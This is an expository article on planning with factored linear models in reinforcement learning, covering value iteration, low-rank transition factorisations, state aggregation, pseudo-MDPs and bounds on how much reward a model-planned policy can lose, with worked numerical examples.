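# Factored linear models in reinforcement learning: when planning in a compressed model still gives a near-optimal policy

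## What is the planning problem, and when is a policy near-optimal?

A factored linear model is a compressed description of a decision problem that unfolds over many steps. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. Such problems often have too many possible situations for a computer to treat each one separately. A factored linear model replaces the full table of which situations lead to which others with two much smaller tables, whose product approximates the full one. The program plans in the small model and then acts in the real problem, where its performance depends on the errors introduced by compression.

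### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the decision-maker, or agent, observes a state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the earlier history does not matter. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected discounted sum

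r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a solar-powered rover is either in the shade or in the sun, and at each step it can stay or move. Staying earns 0.5 units of energy in the shade and 1 unit in the sun. Moving earns nothing and puts the rover in the other place. Every transition is certain. If the wheels slipped one time in five, a move from the shade would put the rover in the sun with probability 0.8 and leave it in the shade with probability 0.2. Let γ be 0.9.

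A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function V^π gives the expected discounted reward of starting in each state and following π. The action-value function Q^π(s,a) gives the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. V* and Q* are the best achievable values. RL Theory's *Introductions*, lecture notes from a University of Alberta course, prove that in a finite MDP a single policy without memory or randomness attains V* in every state. The rover therefore has only four policies worth considering. With S states and A actions, there are A^S such policies, so comparing them all is practical only for tiny problems.

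If the rover starts in the sun, staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and no policy can do better because no reward exceeds 1. If it starts in the shade, staying there forever is worth half as much, 5. Moving to the sun immediately gives no reward now and a value of 10 from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting one step before moving is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. So V* is 9 in the shade and 10 in the sun.

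These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ], with the sum running over next states s′.

The bracketed expression is Q*(s,a). In the shade it equals 8.6 for staying and 9 for moving; in the sun it equals 10 for staying and 8.1 for moving. Choosing the action with the largest value is called greedy one-step lookahead, because the agent considers one step explicitly and relies on the value function for everything after that. Greedy lookahead from V* gives an optimal policy. Greedy lookahead from any other value function V may not, and the main question about planning in approximate models is how much worse the resulting policy can be.

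### Policy error

The policy error of π at a state is V*(s) − V^π(s), the value lost by following π instead of an optimal policy. A rover that always stays put loses 4 in the shade and nothing in the sun. Much of the theory measures a function by its supremum norm ‖·‖, its largest absolute value over all states. For this rover, ‖V* − V^π‖ = 4.

RL Theory defines a policy as ε-optimal if its value is within ε of optimal in every state. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, use "near-optimal" more loosely, for a policy whose loss is small in the states one cares about. The first definition measures loss in the supremum norm, which gives a state the agent almost never visits the same weight as one it visits often. They call this norm "rather unforgiving" for that reason, and derive bounds in other norms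 too. In any norm, ε means little without the scale of the rewards, since a guarantee of losing at most 0.5 is useless if no policy can earn more than 0.01.

### Value iteration and the contraction property

Value iteration computes V* by using the Bellman equation as an update rule. It starts with any V, substitutes it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new V, and repeats. We write T for this update. If V starts at zero, the rover's values change as follows.

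| Updates | V(shade) | V(sun) | Distance to V* | Greedy action in the shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | stay |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | stay |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 8.1 | move |
| 3 | 1.71 | 2.71 | 7.29 | move |

The distance, in the supremum norm, shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each time. This is no accident of the example. Suppose two value functions U and V differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed state and action, the two brackets in the Bellman equation differ by γ times a weighted average of the differences between U and V, with the transition probabilities as weights. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so the brackets differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap: if the score of every action shifts by at most γd, the best score does too. Hence

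‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ‖U − V‖.

An update with this property is a γ-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, a function that the update leaves unchanged, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting function. The fixed point of T is V*. The averaging step relies on each row of transition probabilities being non-negative and summing to one. Compressed models sometimes have rows that break this rule, and then the contraction must be ensured in another way.

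In practice nobody knows V*, so nobody can read off the fourth column of the table. What one can measure is how far a single update moves V. The triangle inequality connects the two. Since TV* = V*,

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + ‖TV − TV*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + γ‖V − V*‖.

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

‖V − V*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ / (1 − γ).

The distance from V to the fixed point is at most the distance from V to its own update, divided by 1 − γ. In the table, the third update changes the rover's values by at most 0.81, and 0.81/0.1 = 8.1 is exactly the distance to the fixed point before that update. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, who credit the inequality to Dimitri Bertsekas, state it for any contraction, with the contraction's own factor in place of γ. This generality makes it useful for compressed models, where the update acts on a short list of numbers and has a different fixed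 point. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) give a bound in the other direction for the update of a fixed policy in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. If two functions are a distance d apart, their update errors (V minus its update) differ by at most (1 + γ)d, so a function close to the fixed point cannot move far in one update.

### What 1/(1 − γ) means

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, the total weight of all present and future steps. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is also the largest value any state can have. The inequality above multiplies the change from one update by this factor, so if one update moves V by 0.01, V may be off by as much as 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. Planning also takes longer when γ is larger. By the iteration count in RL Theory's notes, value iteration from zero is guaranteed to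 come within 0.1 of V* after 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and after 688 at γ = 0.99.

The same factor appears again when one passes from values to policies. Suppose V is within ε of V* everywhere, and π is the greedy policy for V. Lookahead through V misjudges each action by at most γε. The action it picks can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2γε, if the picked action looks γε too good and the best one γε too bad. The policy may repeat this sacrifice at every step, and the discounted total is

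‖V* − V^π‖ ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ).

RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* attributes this bound to Singh and Yee (1994). The constant cannot be improved, and the rover's loss can come close to the bound. Suppose its value function is wrong by only 0.23 in each state, giving 9.23 in the shade instead of 9 and 9.77 in the sun instead of 10. Staying in the shade now scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.23 = 8.807, and moving scores 0.9 × 9.77 = 8.793. The rover therefore stays, and it stays forever because the comparison is the same at every step. Each step loses 0.4, the gap between Q* for moving and for staying, and the total discounted loss is 4, just under the bound of 4.14. At γ = 0.99 the true values are 99 and 100, and an error of 0.25 in each state is enough to keep the rover in the shade, at a loss of 49.

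But the bound describes a worst case and can far exceed the actual loss. After two rounds of value iteration, the rover's values are off by 8.1, yet greedy lookahead already yields the optimal policy. The bound for that row of the table is about 146, in a problem where no policy can have a return above 10. Errors matter only if they change how the actions rank. Errors that shift all values by the same amount are harmless, but the small errors that reduced the rover's return by 4 had opposite signs in the two states.

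### Transition tables and their rank

For a single action, the transition probabilities form a matrix with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, or S² numbers in all. Many such matrices contain a lot of redundancy. Suppose four states have the rows (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). The third row is half the first plus half the second, and the fourth is 0.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. All four rows can be built from the first two, and the matrix has rank 2. In general, the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows whose multiples, which may be negative, can be added to produce every row.

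A matrix of rank k is the product of a tall matrix with k columns and a wide matrix with k rows. In the example, the wide matrix holds the two basic rows, and the tall one holds the recipes (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). The factorisation is not unique, because one can mix the k intermediate numbers in any reversible way in one factor and undo the mixing in the other.

Computing expected next-state values takes less work if one first multiplies V by the wide matrix, which gives k numbers, and then multiplies the result by the tall matrix, which gives a value for each of the S states. With a million states and k = 50, the two factors have a hundred million entries in total, while the full matrix has a trillion. Factored linear models use such a product, P ≈ DK, as an approximation, even when the true P has a much higher rank.

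### Too many states

The savings matter because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe a situation. With d yes-or-no variables there are 2^d states, so twenty variables give about a million states and a hundred give about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could list. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. One round of value iteration takes on the order of S²A arithmetic operations because it goes through every transition table.

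A better exact algorithm would not help much. RL Theory presents a theorem of Chen and Wang (2017) that any algorithm that takes the problem as tables and guarantees a policy within δ of optimal needs on the order of S²A operations on some MDP. This holds for every δ below γ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 it applies even when the policy is allowed to lose almost 9 out of a possible 10. The proof uses MDPs in which a third of the states give a reward of 1 forever and another third give 0 forever. In each remaining state, one action leads to the group with reward 1 and every other action leads to the group with reward 0. To find out where an action leads, the algorithm has to search a long row of zeros for the one nonzero entry, and it has to do this for every action in every remaining state.

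One way to make planning easier is to let the algorithm query a simulator and ask it only for a good action in the current state. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs* (2020) cites a 2002 result by Kearns and colleagues that the effort then no longer depends on the number of states, but without further structure it grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A compact description of the problem is not enough either. Factored MDPs, which despite the name are different from factored linear models, describe the transitions variable by variable, and planning in them is still provably hard.

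A low-rank product is a more convenient short description because the agent can plan with the k intermediate numbers. It then computes its action in each state when it gets there, so it never has to write down the whole policy. However, the product usually doesn't match the true model exactly.

A model can be wrong and still produce an optimal policy. Suppose a model of the rover has the right rewards but gives a move out of the shade only an even chance of success, when the move in fact always succeeds. The shade's value under this model is about 8.2 instead of 9, but planning still picks the move. The policy remains optimal as long as the model's chance of success is above one in nine, so the probability can be off by more than 0.8 without harming the policy. Just below that threshold, the rover stays in the shade and loses 4 of the 9 units of value it could have had. We therefore need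 to know which errors a smaller model can make without harming the policy.

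## What is a factored linear model, and how does one plan with it?

A factored linear model predicts the value of the next state in two steps. The right factor K compresses a value function V, which has one number for every state, to a short vector u = KV with k numbers. The left factor D turns the short vector back into predictions for every state. It has a separate matrix D^a for each action a, and the entry of D^a u for state s is the expected value of the next state when the agent takes action a in s. Together, the two steps replace the transition probabilities:

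P^a ≈ D^a K, for every action a.

K is the same for all actions, so only D describes what the actions do. The k numbers can be the values of k chosen states, averages over k groups of states, or weighted sums with no obvious meaning. Yao, Szepesvári and colleagues introduced these models in *Pseudo-MDPs and Factored Linear Action Models* (2014) as a common form for several older methods. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári analyse a version with exact rewards and approximate transitions, and describe the extension to approximate rewards as routine. If K leaves V unchanged, D is an ordinary uncompressed model, so any result that holds for all factored linear models also holds for ordinary models.

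A factored MDP, in which a state is a list of variables, uses a different kind of product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the probability of a next state as a product of one probability per variable, each of which depends on the action and a few of the current variables. A problem can have a short description of this kind even when D and K cannot compress it. For example, if a state consists of twenty yes-or-no variables that never change, twenty simple rules describe the transitions completely, but the transition matrix is the identity matrix with about a million rows. No row is a linear combination of the others, so no product through a smaller space reproduces the matrix.

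### Planning with short vectors

Planning in the compressed space is a form of value iteration. It starts with any short vector u and repeats the update

u_i ← max over a of [K(r^a + γD^a u)]_i, for i = 1, …, k,

where r^a lists the rewards for action a in every state. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. D^a u predicts the next state's value from every state. Discounting this prediction and adding the reward gives action a a score in every state. K compresses these scores to k numbers, and for each of the k positions the update keeps the largest number that any action achieves. If the updates converge, the result is the compressed solution u*.

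Written this way, each round still passes through all the states. But K is linear, so

K(r^a + γD^a u) = Kr^a + γ(KD^a)u.

Kr^a is a vector of k numbers and KD^a is a k × k matrix. The planner computes both once for each action, then works only with short vectors and small matrices instead of applying DK to value functions over all states.

*Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Precup and Pineau, 2014), the source of the letters D and K, explains this swap intuitively. Suppose both factors contain only non-negative numbers and each of their rows sums to one. The k dimensions can then be treated as artificial states. A row of D gives the probabilities of moving from a real state to each artificial one, and a row of K gives the probabilities of moving from an artificial state to each real one. DK then describes moves between real states by way of an artificial state, while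 KD describes moves between artificial states by way of a real one. KD is therefore the transition table of a small MDP, which any standard planning method can solve. In the paper's version, D is the same for all actions and K varies by action, but the swap works the same way.

The vector u* is not yet a policy, because it has only k entries and the agent may find itself in any state. To act in state s, the agent computes

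r(s,a) + γ(D^a u*)(s)

for every action and takes the action with the largest score. This rule is the model policy π̂. The largest score itself is U*(s), the expanded solution at s. K plays no part at this stage, and the agent needs only the rows of D for the state it is in, so the method also works when the set of states is infinite, as long as k is finite.

### How much work compression saves

A problem with 10,000 states and 10 actions has a transition table of 10⁸ entries for each action, or 10⁹ in all. With 50 compressed dimensions, K and the ten matrices D^a have 500,000 entries each, or 5.5 million in total. Planning uses ten 50-by-50 matrices and ten reward vectors of length 50.

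| | Full model | Factored model, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe the transitions | 1 billion | 5.5 million |
| Multiplications to prepare the small matrices, once | none | up to 250 million |
| Multiplications per round of value iteration | 1 billion | 25,000 |
| Multiplications to choose an action in one state | 100,000 | 500 |

The preparation takes about a quarter of the computation of one round in the full model. It needs no arithmetic if K selects the values of 50 chosen states, because KD^a then consists of the 50 rows of D^a that belong to those states. In general, Barreto and colleagues count on the order of k²A operations per round of planning, where A is the number of actions, so the computation per round no longer depends on the number of states.

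These figures assume that D and K are given. Barreto and colleagues warn that computing the factors from a known transition table can take more work than solving the original problem, which fits with Chen and Wang's lower bound for planners that take the problem as full tables. Factoring therefore saves work only if one can build D and K from data or from knowledge of the problem, without first writing down P.

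### Merging states into groups

The simplest factored linear models come from treating similar states as one. Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, define hard aggregation as assigning every state to exactly one group. Suppose each group has one representative state. Then K maps a value function to its values at the k representative states, and the entry of D^a for state s and group j is the probability that action a takes the agent from s into group j.

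Take again the four states with the rows (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Put states 1 and 2 into one group and states 3 and 4 into another. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives the rows of D: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). If states 1 and 3 are the representatives, the rows of K are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and the product DK has the rows

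(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8, 0).

The model gives each group the right probability but places all of it on the group's representative state. Its state-to-state transition probabilities are badly wrong, but its predictions of expected next value are exact for any value function that is constant within each group. The predictions can be wrong when values differ within a group. For example, if states 1 and 2 have values 4 and 6, the true expected next value from state 1 is 5, but the model's prediction is 4.

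The small product KD consists of the rows of D for states 1 and 3, namely (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so planning takes place in an ordinary two-state MDP in which each group behaves like its representative. But when the agent acts, it uses the rewards and the row of D for the state it is actually in, so it can choose different actions in two states of the same group. This ability depends on how one builds D. Yao (2016), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning with State and Action Abstractions*, starts with a finished small MDP over the groups and copies each group's transition row to all its members. The predictions are then the same for every state in a group, so only differences in immediate reward can lead to different actions.

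Groups can also overlap. In what Li and Bertsekas call soft aggregation, a state near the border between two groups belongs partly to each. They also cover coarse grids, where the representatives are grid points and the value of a state in between is a weighted average of the values at the surrounding points. If a state on a line is a quarter of the way from one grid point to the next, the weights could be 0.75 for the nearer point and 0.25 for the farther one.

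K can average over each group instead of reading single states, and in the four-state example this works better. If its rows are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), DK reproduces the true table exactly. But with several actions, averaging has a drawback, because the best action may differ from state to state within a group.

### A fork where the model picks the wrong action

A small example with three states shows how a modelling error can affect the policy. Let γ be 0.9. State x2 gives a reward of 0.1 at every step forever, so its value is 1. State x3 gives no reward at any step, so its value is 0. In x1 the agent chooses between action a1, which gives no reward and leads to x2, and action a2, which gives an immediate reward of 0.85 and leads to x3.

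K picks out the values of x2 and x3. D is exact except in the row for action a1 in state x1, which assigns probability 0.9 to x2 and 0.1 to x3. In fact, this action always leads to x2.

States x2 and x3 each lead back to themselves, so KD is the two-by-two identity matrix for both actions. When u starts at zero, its first entry goes through 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 and converges to 1, while its second entry stays at 0. The compressed solution u* = (1, 0) gives the exact values of both states.

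The error comes in only when the agent reaches x1 and looks ahead:

| Action in x1 | Score in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.81 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| a2 | 0.85 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.85 | 0.85 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.85 |

The agent takes a2 and loses 0.05. It would never discover this loss from its own returns, because the model's estimate for x1 is 0.85, which is exactly what the agent collects.

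The rover could tolerate an error of more than 0.8 in a transition probability. Here an error of 0.1 is enough to change the agent's choice, because the two actions are so close in value. In the model, a1 has the higher value only if the probability of x2 is above about 0.944. But even with a far worse row for a1 in x1, the agent could not lose more than 0.05, the true difference between the actions.

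The same error has a different effect in the row for x2. Suppose the row for x1 is now exact, but the model gives x2 a 0.9 probability of staying where it is and a 0.1 probability of moving to x3. K reads x2, so this row is part of KD and planning uses it in every round. The value of x2 in the compressed solution falls from 1 to 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.53, and the score of a1 falls to 0.47. An error in a row that K reads accumulates over all future steps, whereas an error in any other row counts only once, in the final lookahead. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use a fork of the same shape, with other rewards and some negative entries in the model, to show that one of their error bounds cannot be improved.

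### When the compressed solution exists

Ordinary value iteration converges because a weighted average of differences cannot exceed the largest difference, and the compressed update needs a similar guarantee. If two short vectors u and w differ by at most d in any entry, the numbers that the update compares for a given action differ by γ(KD^a)(u − w). In position i, this is at most γd times the sum of the absolute values in row i of KD^a. If no row of any KD^a has an absolute sum above 1, the update is a γ-contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point u*, and the iteration converges to it from any starting vector. The fixed point and convergence are still guaranteed for sums slightly above 1 as long as γ times the largest sum is below 1, which at γ = 0.9 allows sums up to about 1.11.

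Aggregation always passes this test. Both of its factors contain probabilities, so the rows of KD are non-negative and sum to one. Other models can fail it, even with a single compressed dimension. If KD = 1.2, the compressed reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, the update is u ← 1 + 1.08u, which grows without limit. Adding an action that gives zero reward and ends the process changes the update to u ← max(1 + 1.08u, 0). The right-hand side is larger than u for every u, so no fixed point exists. Fitting a model to data in the usual way can also cause such failures. Yao and colleagues give a two-state problem in which a least-squares fit produces a row whose absolute values sum to about 1.69. Value iteration with this model diverged, and when they solved for the value of each policy directly, the planner switched back and forth between policies.

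Earlier work ruled this out with stronger assumptions. According to Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, it either required both factors to consist of probabilities, or had K return the values at single states and required that DK not expand distances in the supremum norm. The condition on DK covers every state, which means 100,000 rows in the problem with 10,000 states and 10 actions. With infinitely many states, nobody could check it row by row. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári need the condition only for KD, which has 500 rows in that problem. This condition is also easier to enforce while fitting a model, as Yao and colleagues had already done in 2014 by constraining the model only at the next states that appeared in their data.

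It is not obvious that a condition on the small product is enough, because the expanded solution is a value function over all states. The proof is short. Let L be the lookahead step that turns a short vector into a value function:

(Lu)(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(D^a u)(s)].

Applying L and then K, written KL, takes a short vector to another short vector. Applying K and then L, written LK, takes a value function to another value function and is ordinary value iteration with DK in place of P. If K picks out the values of individual states, taking the maximum over actions before or after applying K gives the same result, so KL is exactly the compressed update.

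Now suppose KL is a contraction with fixed point u*, and let U* = Lu*. Then

LKU* = L(KLu*) = Lu* = U*,

so U* is a fixed point of LK. It is also the only one. If V is any fixed point of LK, then KL(KV) = K(LKV) = KV, which means that KV is a fixed point of KL and must equal u*. It follows that V = LKV = Lu* = U*.

This argument does not require LK to be a contraction, and the fork shows how it can fail to be one. If we change the model's row for a1 in x1 to (3, −2), two value functions that differ by 1 in x2 and by 1 in the opposite direction in x3 give predictions for a1 in x1 that differ by 5, or by 4.5 after discounting. A single update can therefore stretch distances by a factor of 4.5. But K does not use the value at x1, so KD is still the identity matrix and u* is still (1, 0). The differences in x2 and x3 shrink by a factor of 0.9 in each round, and the difference in x1 shrinks at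 the same rate one round later. After 16 rounds, the full update has brought any two value functions closer together than they started.

Even a poor model can have a u*. With the row (3, −2), the score of a1 in x1 is 2.7, three times its true value. The agent chooses correctly only because the error happens to favour the better action.

If K averages over states, u* still exists as long as KD passes the test, but U* may no longer be a fixed point of LK, because the average of the best scores is not always the best average score. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári prove that, in finite dimensions, a linear K avoids this problem only if each entry of its output is the value at a single state, possibly multiplied by a non-negative constant.

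### Models whose rows are not probabilities

A row such as (3, −2) sums to one but is not a probability distribution, because it has a negative entry. Yao and colleagues call a model a pseudo-MDP if it has states, actions and rewards like an MDP but its "transition probabilities" may be negative or fail to sum to one. The product DK always defines a pseudo-MDP, though not necessarily an MDP, since the definition of a factored linear model does not require the entries of DK to be probabilities.

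One reason to allow such numbers is that they can make a model smaller. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) admits signed transition models because some families of models have a compact description only if they include members that are not probabilities. Negative numbers can help even when the product itself is a proper transition table. Suppose there are four states and one action, which leads from each state to one of two states with equal probability: from state 1 to state 1 or 2, from state 2 to 1 or 3, from state 3 to 2 or 4, and from state 4 to 3 or 4. The transition rows are

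(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

The fourth row is the second plus the third minus the first, so three compressed dimensions reproduce the table exactly if D may contain a −1. If both factors must be non-negative, terms cannot cancel, and an exact product needs four dimensions, which gives no compression.

This example also shows that the test on KD is sufficient but not necessary for planning to converge. If K consists of the first three rows, the third row of KD is (−0.5, 1, 0.5), whose absolute values sum to 2, so the test fails. Planning still converges because there is only one action and DK is the true table.

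Another reason is that turning a pseudo-MDP into a proper MDP can make the model worse. The obvious way to do this is to divide each row by the sum of its absolute values. Yao and colleagues give two examples, both with two states and γ = 0.9, in which this spoils a model that worked.

In the first example there is only one action. State 1 gives a reward of 1, and from there the process stays in state 1 with probability 0.01 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.99. State 2 gives no reward, and the process never leaves it. The value of state 1 is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1.009. The paper and Yao's thesis both print this value as 0.01, which does not fit the stated rewards and probabilities. Now suppose a model gives state 1 the row (0.01, 0), leaving out the move to state 2. The model's value for state 1 is still 1.009, because state 2 has a value of 0. Rescaling turns the row into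 (1, 0). The process then stays in state 1 forever and collects a reward of 1 at every step, which gives state 1 a value of 10.

In the second example, rewards depend on transitions, and rescaling changes the policy. In state 1, action a1 returns to state 1 with probability 0.01 and earns a reward of 100. Otherwise it leads to state 2 with no reward. Action a2 always leads to state 2 and earns 100. State 2 gives a reward of 10 at every step forever, so its value is 100. Taking a2 in state 1 therefore has value 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190, while always taking a1 there has value of about 91.

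The model again leaves out the move from state 1 to state 2 under a1. This time the omission affects the value of a1, because state 2 is worth 100. When a1 is followed by a2, the model's value for a1 is only 2.7, while the true value is about 92. The planner still chooses correctly, because a2 is the better action even at a1's true value. After rescaling, a1 appears to yield a reward of 100 at every step forever, for a total value of 1,000. The planner then chooses a1 and gets about 91 instead of 190.

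Part of this failure comes from how the model handles rewards. Rescaling raises the expected immediate reward of a1 from 1 to 100. If the planner kept the correct reward of 1 and rescaled only the transitions, a1 followed by a2 would score 1 + 0.9 × 190 = 172, and the planner would still choose a2. But rescaling can make a planner choose the wrong action even when its rewards are exact. If the first example had a second action with a reward of 2 that led straight to state 2, that action would be worth 2, and always taking the original action would be worth 1.009. The unscaled model ranks them correctly, but in the rescaled model the original action is worth 10, so the planner chooses it.

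These examples favour the unscaled model partly because of where they put the zero point of the rewards. A row that sums to less than one has the same effect as a chance that the process ends and yields no further reward. This does no harm if the missing probability belongs to states that are worth about zero. In a true MDP, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every value by 10, so the best policy stays the same. In the example with the added action, this subtraction lowers the value of state 2 from 0 to −10. The added action is then worth 1 − 9 = −8, and always taking the original one is worth about −8.99. But the unscaled model leaves out the move to state 2 and gives the original action a value of 0, so the planner chooses the wrong action with this model too.

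## How much reward can a policy planned in the compressed model lose?

Long before factored linear models existed, researchers asked how much reward an agent loses by following a policy that is optimal only in an approximate model. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, trace the question to Fox, who approximated MDPs by finite-state ones, and to Ward Whitt's papers on state aggregation. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári start from a bound that goes back to Whitt's 1978 paper and that several later authors rederived, apparently without knowing of it.

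### Accuracy at a single function

Suppose a model has exact rewards but uses transition probabilities P̃ instead of P. Let Ṽ be the model's optimal value function and π̃ a policy that is optimal in the model. For any value function V, we can compare the true expected next value PV with the model's prediction P̃V, for every state and action. The largest absolute difference, ‖(P − P̃)V‖, is the model's prediction error at V. Whitt's bound uses only the error at Ṽ:

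‖V* − V^π̃‖ ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) ‖(P − P̃)Ṽ‖.

The proof applies the contraction inequality twice. Let δ be the prediction error at Ṽ. The model's update leaves Ṽ unchanged. The true update T uses the same rewards and differs only in its predictions of the next value, so it moves Ṽ by at most γδ. Since V* is the fixed point of T, the contraction inequality implies that the distance from Ṽ to V* is at most γδ/(1 − γ).

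We now replace T with the update for the fixed policy π̃, which uses π̃'s action in each state instead of maximizing over actions. This update is also a γ-contraction, and its fixed point is V^π̃. Since π̃ takes the best action according to the model, the model's version of this update also leaves Ṽ unchanged. So the distance from Ṽ to V^π̃ is also at most γδ/(1 − γ), and adding the two distances gives the bound.

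The transition table has S² entries for each action, but the bound involves only its product with one function. Errors that cancel in this product do not increase the bound. Aggregation models rely on this when they put all the probability of a group on its representative state. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) likewise measures errors in the transitions only by their effect on the value of what comes next.

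If a model's predictions at its own value function Ṽ are exact (δ = 0), Ṽ satisfies the true Bellman equation, whose only solution is V*. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use this case to answer whether judging a model by its own value function is "a self-fulfilling prophecy, prone to failure". When the predictions are only nearly exact, Ṽ can still be far from V*. The factor 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9, allows for this.

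The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For the rover model in which a move out of the shade succeeds only half the time, the prediction error at the model's own value function is about 0.91, so the bound on the loss is 16.4. The actual loss is zero, and no policy in this problem can earn more than 10.

### The bound for factored models

A factored linear model makes its predictions with DK, which may have negative entries. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári assume that K returns the values of single states and that the absolute values in each row of every KD^a sum to at most 1. Under these conditions, u* exists and U* is a fixed point of the full update with DK. They also assume that B = ‖D‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of D, is finite. If each row of D is a probability distribution, B is 1.

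Their theorem bounds the loss of the model policy π̂ by

‖V* − V^π̂‖ ≤ ε(V*) + ε(V^π̂),

where ε(V) is the smaller of the two quantities

ε1(V) = γ‖(P − DK)V‖ + (Bγ²/(1 − γ)) ‖K(P − DK)V‖

and

ε2 = (γ/(1 − γ)) ‖(P − DK)U*‖.

The expression K(P − DK)V contains the prediction errors only at the states whose values K uses. The term ε1 multiplies only these errors by 1/(1 − γ) and counts errors at all other states once.

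The proof splits the loss at the expanded solution U*:

V* − V^π̂ = (V* − U*) + (U* − V^π̂).

It is enough to show that each of the two distances is at most ε2 and at most the matching ε1. To prove the ε2 bound, we can reuse the argument for Whitt's bound with U* in place of Ṽ. That argument uses only the contraction property of the true update, so it holds even if DK has negative entries or stretches distances.

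To get ε1, start from V* instead. As before, L is the lookahead step that turns a short vector into a value function, so LK is one round of value iteration with DK in place of P. Since V* = TV* and U* = LKU*,

‖V* − U*‖ ≤ ‖TV* − LKV*‖ + ‖LKV* − LKU*‖.

In the first term on the right, both updates start from V* and differ only in the transitions they use, so this term is at most γ‖(P − DK)V*‖. In the second term, both updates use the same model but start from different short vectors, KV* and KU* = u*. The lookahead step multiplies the difference between these vectors by D and by γ, so this term is at most γB‖KV* − u*‖.

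It remains to bound the distance between KV* and u*. The compressed update KL is a γ-contraction with fixed point u*, so this distance is at most

‖KV* − KLKV*‖ / (1 − γ).

Since KV* = KTV*, the numerator compares the true update of V* with the model's update of V* only at the states whose values K uses. It is at most γ‖K(P − DK)V*‖. Combining these steps gives ε1(V*). The same steps work for V^π̂, with π̂'s action in place of each maximum.

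If K leaves value functions unchanged and the rows of D are probabilities, ε1(V) reduces to γ/(1 − γ) times the prediction error at V. The new term then has the same factor as Whitt's bound, but uses V* and V^π̂ in place of the model's own value function. The new term gives an advantage when K uses the values of only some states and the model is more accurate at those states than elsewhere.

### What one can check

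Planning produces U*, so one can then estimate ε2. For a given state and action, one draws next states from the real process, averages U* over them, and compares the average with the prediction D^a u*. A bound in the supremum norm requires this comparison at every state and action, which is impossible with a finite sample when there are infinitely many states. But a large discrepancy at any state and action shows where to improve the model.

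By contrast, ε1 involves the true value functions V* and V^π̂. One can estimate V^π̂ by running the policy, but V* is unknown unless someone has already solved the problem. This makes ε1 more useful before planning, when one may know roughly what kind of function V* is. Yao and colleagues make this precise for models in which no row of absolute values sums to more than 1. If some function V is close to V*, the prediction error at V* is at most

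2‖V* − V‖ + ‖(P − DK)V‖.

For example, if V* is within 0.1 of a linear function of position, and the model predicts the expected next value of that function to within 0.05, the error at V* is at most 0.25. So one can build a model that is accurate for a whole family of functions and hope that V* lies near one of them.

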